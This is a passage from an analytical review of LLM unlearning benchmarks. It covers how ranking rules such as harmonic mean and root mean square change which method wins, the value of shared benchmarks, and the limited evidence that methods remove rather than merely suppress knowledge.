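When privacy is left out of the ranking, GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, moves from last place to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The models are identical in both rankings, so a paper that left out privacy could truthfully report that GradDiff was the best of the eight methods.

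A good rule should rank the retrained model first, and the full rule does. Without privacy, the retrained model's score is the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99, or 0.47, although Dorna and colleagues repeat the figure of 0.58 in their second table. With the recalculated score, it would come seventh out of nine, behind six methods that are supposed to imitate it. The rule without privacy therefore rewards excessive forgetting.

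Even under the full rule, more forgetting always counts as better. A simple alternative is to add up each method's distance from the retrained model in the three areas. SimNPO still comes first, with a total distance of 0.39, but UNDIAL (0.77) overtakes RMU (1.04).

The way in which a rule combines scores can also change the winner. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines a score for erasing and a score for retention with the root mean square,

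$$\sqrt{\frac{E^2+R^2}{2}}.$$

The root mean square gives 6.4 to a method that scores 9 for erasing and 1 for retention, which beats a balanced method that scores 6 for both. The harmonic mean would give them 1.8 and 6. The root mean square is an odd choice for unlearning because it is easy to make a model forget everything, and the resulting model is useless.

SimNPO's first place therefore comes from one small model, one benchmark and one way of choosing settings. Dorna and colleagues chose those settings only by how well the model forgot and how useful it remained, which probably favoured ones that made some methods forget too much and lose points for privacy. They acknowledge that other choices could change the ranking. In *K-Bench*, the best method also changed between Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, so Yu, Jiang and colleagues warn that a ranking on a single model reflects the combination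 of method and model.

### The case for shared benchmarks

These problems are a reason to read benchmark results carefully, but the results still have value. Benchmarks take little compute. Running Dorna and colleagues' smallest TOFU model through the process takes about 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a student can check a large laboratory's claim. The shared forget set also lets readers compare methods, which they could not do if each paper invented its own test.

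A benchmark can also provide much stronger evidence against a claim than for it. In the earlier example, 5% of models with true removal fail, compared with 20% of models with only suppression. A failure therefore divides the odds of removal by four, and it would take about eight independent passes to offset it. Benchmark failures have exposed weak methods, including all four simple ones that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU's two-author task.

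Faults are also easier to find in shared tests. Thaker and colleagues could alter the questions in popular benchmarks because the questions were public. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* audited all 398 of the unlearned ones. The OpenUnlearning software grew from 9 methods in an early version of the paper to 13 in the published one.

Another argument for benchmarks is that their rankings are fairly stable. *UnlearningSoup* notes that methods often keep broadly the same order across TOFU's three forget-set sizes, which is some evidence that the order is not random. But the three tasks use the same kind of invented author, the same question format and usually the same metrics, so a flaw in any of these would affect all three.

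### Progress since 2024

Higher scores on the original benchmarks are weak evidence that unlearning has improved. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), which uses GapWiden, reports that adding its procedure to existing methods raised their average forget and retain scores on TOFU from about 0.75 to 0.90. A method could achieve such gains by suppressing the information better without removing it, and the original TOFU questions can't distinguish suppression from removal.

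Tests that check for suppression provide better evidence. In the relearning tests described earlier, models regained much less knowledge after the 2026 methods of Xiao and colleagues and of Sondej and colleagues than after older methods. This is progress in making knowledge harder to recover, at least through the kinds of retraining tested.

There is much less evidence of progress towards removal. Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained invented personal details into a model, then tested twenty published unlearning methods that change the model's parameters. The model acted as an agent that could search for information and use software tools. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool use, summary or final answer. No method demonstrably removed the details. Most left them easy to elicit, stopped the agent from working or failed to match a retrained model.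 One method that trains the model to refuse resisted every attempt at extraction, but the researchers could not verify that it had removed anything. The only approach that made the model forget selectively in their test corrupts the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged.

When the details were in the agent's instructions or in documents it could search, TOFU and MUSE detected no leak, but the agent revealed the details in 22% to 86% of queries. Changing the model's parameters could not have deleted information stored outside them. These figures show that the benchmarks cover only part of a working product, but they are not evidence that unlearning failed to remove the details from the parameters.
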